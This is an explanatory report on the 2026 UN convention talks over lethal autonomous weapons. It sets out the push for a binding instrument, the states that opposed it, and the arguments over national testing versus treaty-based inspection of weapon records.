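The convention's review conference met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

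Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". The experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to A News. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

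Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It also argued that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines, and in September it sought more flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye doesn't want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty.

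The best reason for relying on national measures is that a state's own testers can read secret source code, inspect mission settings and cut a weapon's communications link on a test range, which no government is likely to let a rival do. A treaty that nobody can verify might also restrain only the states that obey it. But leaders in a hurry to get a weapon can take away their own testers' staff or authority, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed.

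Austria wants a binding protocol because it fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. It also told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion without a negotiating mandate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asks for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, which the December draft didn't contain. The case for a treaty is strongest for records, because national rules may require an army to keep them, but only an agreement between states can give a foreign inspector the right to open them.

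The positions of China and the United Kingdom are less clear. Both welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that all members could accept, but neither told the preparatory meeting that the result should be binding.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty wouldn't need consent from states that oppose binding rules, so its members could agree on recorders and inspections from the start. But if the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, their weapons would carry no glass boxes, and inspectors would have no right to ask for their records.
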